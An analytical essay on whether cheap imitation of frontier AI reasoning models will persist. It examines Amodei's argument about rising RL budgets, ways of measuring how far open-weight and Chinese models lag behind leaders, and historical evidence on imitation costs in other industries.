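# Will the window for cheap imitation of frontier reasoning capabilities close or persist?

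## The claim that cheap imitation is temporary

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The American company OpenAI had introduced the reasoning model o1 only four months earlier, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and let anyone download it. According to VentureBeat, o1 cost $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $60 per million tokens of output, while R1 cost $0.55 and $2.19, so o1 was about 27 times as expensive.

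The following Monday, investors worried that the enormous sums going into AI chips might not be justified if a small company could match OpenAI so soon and so cheaply. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 per cent. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (Investing.com, 2025) reports that the $589 billion loss in market value was the largest any company had ever suffered in a day.

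Within days Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published a reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought the panic was misplaced. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models at the time because the technique was so new that nobody had yet spent much on it, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true as everyone moves further up the scaling curve". If he was right, the best reasoning models will come from the few companies that can pay for them. Otherwise, many other developers will be able to reproduce each leading company's advances within months, at a price they can afford.

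### How developers make a reasoning model

Building a reasoning model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text one token at a time. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek pretrained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but leaves it poor at long chains of reasoning.

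Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies the reasoning. The model tries a task many times, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Guo and colleagues first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, with nothing but RL on top of V3. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward *r* for being correct and properly laid out. The program then worked out how far each answer stood above or below its group:

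*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all are properly laid out. A correct answer gets an *A* of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem. Over 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1, which went through further stages to make its writing readable, scored 79.8 per cent, compared with the 74 per cent OpenAI had reported for o1.

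A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. R1 displays its traces in full. OpenAI showed o1 users only a summary, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Traces are valuable to competitors because they can be used for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs or judgements of another (the teacher). A student that learns from worked solutions can skip much of the trial and error. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, and its licence lets anyone else distil R1 too, which most other companies forbid for their own models.

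R1 is also an open-weight model. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are free to download, so anyone with enough hardware can run it or train it further. Customers can use o1 only through OpenAI's service. Running a trained model, whether to answer a question or to work as an agent, is called inference. RL also involves a lot of inference, since the model has to write all those attempts before they can be scored. For that reason, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in February 2025 that DeepSeek might have used Nvidia's H20 chip for part of R1's second stage. The H20 suits inference better than training, and American rules then still allowed its sale to China.

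### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts from scaling laws, under which more spending on training gives smoothly better results, other things being equal. As an illustration, a model that costs $1 million might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40 per cent, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60 per cent. In this example, each further gain of 20 points requires ten times the spending.

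Better methods shift this curve. Amodei calls such an improvement a compute multiplier, compute being the amount of calculation that goes into a model. With a 2x multiplier, the 40 per cent model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Companies often find small multipliers (about 1.2x) and occasionally find very large ones (about 10x), and Amodei guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. According to Amodei, companies put all the savings into training a better model and raise the budget as well, because a more capable model is worth so much.

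The last step in Amodei's argument is that companies changed the kind of training they scale up. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they added RL for reasoning, and at the start of 2025 they had all only begun to scale it, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A company with a good pretrained model could therefore get close to o1 for very little money. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to be brief, since companies were already working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

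On this account, R1 was a lesser achievement than V3, the model DeepSeek had released a month earlier and which Amodei credited with genuine engineering advances. He judged V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal less cost. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Amodei accepted that figure but pointed out that the company reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. So the cheap part of the imitation was the RL stage, which built on an expensive base model. But DeepSeek also released V3's weights, so the next follower could meet the requirement for a strong pretrained model simply by downloading one.

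Rising RL budgets will make cheap imitation temporary only if four conditions hold. Reasoning must keep improving as RL spending grows, followers must be unable to increase their own budgets at the same pace, falling costs must not soon give them the same capability, and there must be no shortcut that lets them avoid the cost of RL. Amodei argued for the first condition and, for Chinese companies, tied the second to the supply of chips. He left out the fourth, declining in a footnote to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models. This is a large omission because a student model trained on finished reasoning traces avoids most of the cost of the teacher's trial and error.

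Anthropic later gave the shortcut a great deal of weight. Its policy paper *2028* appeared in May 2026, sixteen months after Amodei wrote "rapidly". The paper still described Chinese developers as "not far behind" and put the American lead at several months or more. It attributed their closeness to their talent, loopholes in the chip rules and large-scale distillation of American models.

### The case for export controls

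Amodei discusses the crossover point in only a few sentences of an essay about export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He was defending the controls against the charge that DeepSeek had shown them to be useless. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and he argued that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many chips. The controls would achieve much less if cheap imitation were going to last.

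Amodei held this view before R1 existed. On 6 January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger called for strong controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), in The Wall Street Journal, so he had already taken a position when he wrote about R1. Anthropic also sells models in competition with the followers he was writing about. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply on Hugging Face, read the essay as advocacy and disputed its comparison of dates. It objected that the Claude model that beat V3 at coding was a newer version than the one Amodei had dated, which would make DeepSeek's lag shorter than 7 to 10 months. Chinese state media have since made the commercial argument more forcefully, for instance in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

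The argument may still be right, but this is a reason to test the forecast on evidence that does not come from Anthropic. The forecast was also partly conditional. When ChinaTalk asked whether DeepSeek would stay near the frontier, Amodei answered that this depended on how many chips it could get. If Chinese developers fall behind, a chip shortage may be the cause, whatever RL costs. If they keep up, he can attribute this to smuggling and distillation. The forecast needs to be more specific before anyone can judge whether it is right.

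Amodei's concerns have since shifted, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he calls for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, first by coordination among developers in democratic countries and then, if possible, worldwide. This plan depends heavily on how many developers are close to the frontier, and how close they are.

### What it would mean for the window to close

People who argue about whether the window is closing are often talking about different quantities:

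- the cost of reaching a fixed level, such as R1's;
- the lag, meaning the time between a leader's first reaching a level and a follower's reaching it;
- the follower's cost relative to the leader's, for the same level;
- the number of developers close behind.

Suppose, with invented budgets, that a leader and a follower both begin with $1 million training runs, and that over two years the leader's spending grows steadily to $100 million while the follower's reaches $10 million. On Amodei's illustrative curve, and with his guess of a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, the leader's model would then solve about 84 per cent of the coding tasks and the follower's about 64 per cent.

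| What "the window" means | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original 20 per cent level | $1 million | About $60,000 |
| Lag | None | About 7.5 months |
| Follower's cost relative to the leader's, for the level the follower has reached | 100% | About 42% |
| Developers level with the leader | All who can spend $1 million | All who can spend $100 million |

Imitation looks almost free in the first row and expensive in the last, and both impressions are correct. The follower pays $10 million for what cost the leader about $24 million, only because it comes later, when methods are better. That discount could shrink, for example if leaders managed to keep their methods and traces secret. The cost of reaching a fixed level can keep falling indefinitely while the other three measures get worse.

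In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei himself expected many companies to produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply while the front-runners spent much more on stronger ones. A cheap copy of R1 in 2026 is no evidence against him, because his claim was that many companies could not keep making reasoning models that are good by the standards of the time.

The lag measures how far behind a follower is, but not how much of its progress depends on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the AI forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that relies mostly on distillation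 would slow down with them, while one with strong research of its own would catch up, even though both could have the same lag today.

"Follower" is also a broader term than "Chinese developer" or "open-weight developer", though people often use the three interchangeably. OpenAI was first with o1, so every other company that later made a reasoning model was a follower, including Anthropic. Meta, an American company, has released open-weight models, and according to Anthropic, Chinese developers now seem to be withholding their best models. Confusing these categories can lead to a false conclusion in either direction. If Chinese companies stop publishing weights, the best open-weight model will fall further behind the frontier even if no follower does. And a tighter chip embargo could hold back Chinese followers but not American ones, which can buy all the chips they can pay for.

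If Amodei's forecast is right, we should see three changes. First, the lag should lengthen on tests that developers have not seen. A follower can train towards a familiar test and look closer to the leader than it is, and the 2024 AIME questions were already public when DeepSeek trained R1. Second, the cost of staying within about six months of the leader should rise, as it does in the worked example, from $1 million to about $16 million. (Six months is a round figure, somewhat longer than the four months that separated R1 from o1.) Third, fewer developers should manage to stay that close. If the cost rises but just as many companies pay it, imitation has become more expensive but the window has not closed. If the lag grows only for Chinese companies, chips are the likelier explanation.

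Press reports cannot settle whether cheap imitation is temporary, because their assessments change with each release. In July, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the Chinese company Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

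## How far followers trail, and how the lag is measured

To measure the lag, an analyst picks a test score and counts the days between a leader first reaching it and a follower first reaching it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), uses this pair as its worked example. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets the same 130 days from a separate index.

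Estimates of the lag rarely agree this closely. Those for 2026 run from about one month to about ten, and analysts disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Most estimates compare either open-weight models with closed ones (which customers can use only through the developer's service) or Chinese models with American ones. The choice has made little difference since mid-2024. Over that period, *How far behind are open models?* gives nearly the same results when it limits the open-weight models to Chinese ones.

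### Which dates to subtract

The lag is harder to calculate when the follower's score doesn't match any leading model's. Suppose that on some test the leaders' best score rises to 50 per cent on 1 January, 60 per cent on 1 April and 70 per cent on 1 June, and that on 1 July a follower's new model jumps from 45 to 65 per cent. Raschka looks for the first closed model to match or beat the follower's score, which here is the June model, so the lag is one month. An analyst who looked for the last leading model that the follower had overtaken would pick the April one and get three months. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the lag at each. It would record six months at 50 per cent, three months at 55 and 60, and one month at 65. None of these answers is wrong, but published figures differ partly because they are calculated in different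 ways.

All of these figures are backward-looking: they give the age of the frontier that the follower has now matched. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which analysts can only forecast. The two lags differ when leaders change speed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Looking backward, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind American models on one broad index. Looking forward, the trend projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April, until March 2027, a lag of eleven months.

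Amodei's claim is about the forward-looking lag, but nearly all the evidence is backward-looking, so it would show a closing window only slowly. If a leader made an advance tomorrow that no follower could ever copy, the measured lag would still take about a year to reach twelve months.

A backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until a follower releases a better model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka put its lag at 64 days, the time since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

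A follower's lag is lowest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. If a single follower released a model every six months, each one 64 days behind the frontier on its first day, its lag would average about 155 days, or five months. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With twelve months between releases, the average lag would be about eight months, even if each model were still only 64 days behind on release. In practice, several followers release models at different times, which keeps the lag of the best one lower than this.

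### Putting many tests on one scale

Single tests wear out. Once the best models score close to 100 per cent, a test can no longer separate them, so anyone who wants to follow the lag over several years has to combine many tests. A common method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre for AI, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Its formula is

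*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and *p* is the probability that the model solves it. If θ equals δ, the model has an even chance. CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it finds the values that best reproduce a grid of results, giving equal weight to each field it tests.

The formula has a convenient consequence. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), work out as e^(θ − δ), so when one model is more capable than another, its odds are better by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI stretches the scale so that each 200 points triple the odds. On this scale CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026, a score of 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, and 3^(460/200) = 3^2.3, which is about 12.5. GPT-5.5 therefore had about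 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. (Tripling is a rounded figure. In its later reports CAISI equates 400 points with a factor of ten, which would make the answer about 14.)

What this means for test scores depends on how hard the tasks are:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.39 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
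| 90% | 9 | 113 | 99% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 48 percentage points on hard tasks and 9 on easy ones, so a gap in scores is a poor measure of the lag. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the figure at around 3 per cent. Percentages like these shrink whenever both sides approach the maximum score on a test, even if the leader stays just as far ahead in capability.

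CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The 460-point gap alone would not give that estimate, because converting points to months depends on how fast the leaders were improving. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 in early February 2026, and GPT-5.5 beat it by 261 points eleven weeks later. When leaders accelerate like this, a follower can stay eight months behind while the difference in capability widens.

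Scoring each model with a single number also assumes that tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others. If a model is excellent at coding but mediocre at mathematics, its overall score doesn't accurately describe either ability. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that the standard statistical methods were designed for human testing, and that AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the same conditions.

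### Public and private tests

The research group Epoch AI has one of the lowest estimates. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar model, with an extra term for how sharply scores on each benchmark respond to capability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. In a later analysis of 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average of four months.

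For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, re-estimated every model's score each time, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule makes the lag look shorter than a stricter one would. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. That two-month difference is larger than the reported growth in the lag from three months to four. The gap in ECI points also barely changed (about 7 in the earlier period and 8 in the later one, with a margin of 7 to 11).

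CAISI estimates that V4 Pro trails the frontier by eight months, twice Epoch's figure. DeepSeek's technical report, which showed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, would put the lag at only about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and on some of them it also found the models roughly level. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91 per cent for Opus 4.6, and 97 per cent on a public set of competition mathematics, against 92. But it scored only 44 per cent to Opus 4.6's 60 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, and 46 per cent to 63 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning whose questions are closely held.

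We would expect this pattern if followers train towards public tests. They may do so deliberately, by practising on tasks that closely resemble the test, or carelessly, by leaving test questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* shows the same pattern on a larger scale, using about 110 threshold crossings from nine public and eight private benchmarks. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

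The lag measured on private tests could be too high. People who run these tests do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often run open-weight models through other companies that promise to keep no data. Some of these hosts have software faults that make a model slightly worse and are hard to detect. The study also points out that OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test that the study counts as private, and that closed models may have had more exposure than open-weight ones to the ARC questions. Both would make the leading models seem to have reached a given level earlier than they did. The first model to cross a threshold has also often had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of one.

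But bad hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond as a check, and still found a lag of eight months. A lag of more than six months on unfamiliar tests in spring 2026 therefore looks real.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, with GPT-5.2 of December 2025. That six-month lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but the two figures are not directly comparable because CAISI had changed its tests in between. The new set left out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old. GLM-5.2's scores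 in mathematics were also 5 to 10 per cent lower without special instructions that Z.ai supplied.

### One model, several lags

The estimates below, all for Kimi K3 in July 2026, show how much the choice of index can matter. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two of the indexes.

| Index and method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
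| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, day the weights came out (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| ECI, nearest American models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |

The lowest and highest estimates of the lag both come from scaling01. Kimi K3 does best on short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and these make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index. It matched Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, but on FrontierMath it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI a better measure of general capability, though Kimi K3's ECI score was preliminary.

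The mathematics is probably the more relevant of the two to Amodei's claim, which was about reasoning, though the distinction is not clean because developers now use RL to train coding agents too. Epoch has also tested a kind of reasoning that few developers would think to train for. In September 2026 it asked models about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

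The lag has been similar in cyberattacks, the area government testers care most about. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July 2026 results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had each model attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second comparison less weight because it has few such networks. In AISI's internal tests during 2025, the cyber lag had been 6 to 10 months, so by this measure it had shrunk.

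Open-weight models may not have kept up with the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will repeat it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks. In July, Kimi K3 was still well short of the newest American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October, Epoch AI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

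### The dispute over the trend

The Decoder published *China is falling behind in the AI race* after CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro in May. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up and that the old rule of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

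The most careful argument that followers are catching up comes from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because developers train towards each benchmark until it is useless. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose tests typical of each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. They ran most of the tests themselves, with the open-weight models set up as users would have run them at release.

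In the reasoning era, followers took 8.5 months to catch up, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

That conclusion depends heavily on where each era begins and ends. Going from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to halving, but going from 8.5 to 6 is a fall of less than a third, and GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. The 8.5-month figure is also open to question. The original R1 fell 12 points short of o1 on their combined score, so they measured the lag up to the release of the updated R1. Raschka and *How far behind are open models?* both count the original R1 as having matched o1, at 4.3 months. If we start from 4.3 months, the catch-up time did not halve in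 the agentic era and may have grown a little.

Measuring how long followers take to match an era's first model also leaves out the leaders' later releases. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Matching the first model is less of an achievement when newer ones follow sooner, and SemiAnalysis calculates that the two companies together released a new model every 51 days in this era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

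On the other side, *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown on both public and private tests, which have no benchmarks in common. Training towards public tests can explain why the lag is so much shorter on them, but not why it has grown on both. A weakness of this evidence is that it starts from R1, the closest that open-weight models had come to the frontier, so almost any later record would look like a decline. Developers also reported much of the older data themselves.

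Most likely, the lag lengthened by a few months after R1 and has since risen and fallen without a clear trend. Amodei's forecast implies a longer lag on tests that developers have not seen, and the private benchmarks show one, but they don't show followers falling steadily further behind. On Raschka's measure, which uses one fixed scale, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag shrinks across that series, but the only recent models in it are Moonshot's. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, so being American and free of export controls was not enough to keep a follower close.

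### What release dates leave out

Every estimate so far measures the lag from the leader's release of a model, but leaders often have the model well before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, while Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score, reached the public only in June. Dating that level of capability from February instead of June would add about three and a half months to the lag of any model that later matched it.

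Followers hold models back too, though, and only the difference in delay affects the lag. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might account for about a month. The delay matters most if leaders are keeping their best models private for longer than they used to, because followers will then seem to be catching up, judging by public releases, while actually falling behind. scaling01 thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success. Cloutier and colleagues find the argument less convincing because they estimate that the delay before Fable 5 was 114 days, about half the delay before GPT-4.

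Benchmarks also don't measure how much a model costs to run. scaling01 argues that this makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are, since Kimi K3 is a very large model and generates more text than American models to reach an answer. AISI's figures suggest the opposite, at least on tasks that both models it compared always solved, where GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 at advertised prices. Prices include profit margins, so they are a poor measure of the computing involved, but a customer choosing between the two would see a model that came four months later and cost less on these tasks.

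The lag on ordinary work is more uncertain. Leaders have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models, so *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag is even longer on real tasks than on private tests. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it, even though Kimi K3 could outscore it on the tests they chose.

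### The day the lag was due to reach zero

The open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the lag, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not expect this to happen. The same company publishes results for 18 separate benchmarks, and when Dborin repeated the exercise on all of them, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The trend in the headline index largely reflected coding. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

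Raschka measured the lag on that same day, 3 December. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the lag was 93 days. This does not strictly refute the line, because Raschka used a different index, the Progress Index. But Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, so that index is a poor basis for a long trend anyway.

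Other extrapolations are no more reliable. In July, scaling01 fitted curves to the Intelligence Index that projected Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but curves fitted to the ECI never showed them overtaking. A straight line through any shrinking lag will eventually reach zero and turn negative, whatever made the lag shrink. But a follower that relies on imitation cannot match an advance before someone else makes it, so its lag should level off somewhere above zero unless it starts making advances itself.

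## What imitation cost in earlier technologies

A follower's distance behind the leader depends partly on how much cheaper it is to copy an advance than to make one. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner first tried to measure this difference in a 1981 study of 48 new products, most of them chemicals and drugs. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long.

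Mansfield later described in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* how they got these figures. They asked firms in the north-eastern United States what each product had cost to develop and introduce, including research, prototypes, plant, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. They then compared this with the same costs for a legal imitation. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what it would cost to copy the other 14.

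Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40 per cent of the innovator's or above 90 per cent. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had gained know-how from making related products and had not disclosed it in its patents.

A simple model shows how the ratio can vary this much. Suppose the leader spends *D* on discovery, including all the experiments that failed, and *P* on plant and production. A follower that learns from the leader's success avoids a share *s* of the discovery cost but still has to pay for its own plant:

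follower's cost / leader's cost = ((1 − *s*)*D* + *P*) / (*D* + *P*)

If the follower avoids three-quarters of the discovery cost, and discovery makes up 80 per cent of the leader's spending, the copy costs 40 per cent as much as the original. If discovery makes up only 20 per cent, the copy costs 85 per cent as much. Amodei in effect argues that RL is moving from the first situation to the second, as computing costs outgrow the cost of finding out what works.

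Mansfield's imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's own research, so it can differ from the lag behind the leader's release. If a leader took two years to develop a product, an average imitator would need about 17 months. It would trail by 17 months if it started on the day of the leader's release, but by only five if it had started a year earlier. A lag may therefore be short partly because the follower was already working on the same idea.

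### What protects an innovator

Patents did little to stop imitation. Competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of copying by 11 per cent. Drugs were the main exception. Patents raised the cost of copying them by about 30 per cent, because without a patent a competitor could often work out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply.

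Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business what did protect their innovations. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
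| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Cutting costs quickly through experience | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Secrecy works better for processes than for products because a firm has to release its products, and competitors can then take them apart. The managers also rated reverse engineering as a better way to learn about products (4.8) than about processes (4.1). A reasoning model's training recipe is a process and its output is a product, so we expect the recipe to be easier to protect than anything competitors can learn from the output.

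Levin and colleagues also asked managers what copying would cost as a share of the innovator's research budget. For a major unpatented product, the most common answer was 51 to 75 per cent, close to Mansfield's average, and in most industries copying would take one to three years. The typical industry had three to five firms capable of copying a major innovation, compared with six to ten for an ordinary one. These figures are managers' opinions rather than accounting records, and the sample left out most start-ups, but they suggest that it is normal for only a handful of firms to be able to copy a major innovation.

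The cost and time of copying were almost unrelated to how much protection managers thought lead time gave them. An innovator can earn enough from a short lead to justify the expense, even if a cheap copy is certain to follow, so leaders might keep investing if imitation stayed cheap.

### Why copying takes research

When the managers rated ways of learning about a competitor's technology, independent research came top. That looks like a strange way to copy something. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain it by arguing that a firm needs related knowledge of its own before it can recognise, understand and use what others have found. They call this ability absorptive capacity. In outline, their model is:

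new knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (competitors' findings that leak out + outside science)

A firm's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use outside knowledge, grows with its own research. In a difficult field, a firm that does no research therefore gains very little, even when a lot of knowledge leaks out. If anyone could use the knowledge without special training, the firm's own research would make no difference to how much it learned from others.

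Their evidence that research helps firms learn is indirect. If it does, firms should do more research when the outside knowledge they need is harder to absorb. Across 1,719 business units, research spending rose with the importance of basic science to the industry, but not with the importance of applied science, which the researchers assumed was easier to use. They did not directly measure how hard the knowledge was to absorb, and they studied research budgets rather than successful copying.

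They also describe an extreme case called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to judge which new developments matter, and the cost of returning grows as the field builds on work it missed. DeepSeek was in the opposite position when o1 appeared, because its researchers were already finishing V3. The low cost of R1 therefore doesn't indicate what a company starting from nothing would have paid.

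### Chips: the price of the factory

Ideas spread easily in the early chip industry. Levin and colleagues suggest that strong intellectual property rights might have prevented the industry's rapid progress in the 1950s and 1960s. The number of firms at the leading edge has since fallen sharply.

Around 2001, roughly two dozen companies could make chips at the 130-nanometre generation. (The numbers once referred to the size of features on the chip and are now mostly labels.) Six reached the 14- or 16-nanometre generation: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. Four reached 7 nanometres, after GlobalFoundries and UMC gave up, and only Intel, Samsung and TSMC reached 3 nanometres. Over the same period, the cost of a leading-edge factory rose from about $2 billion to about $20 billion.

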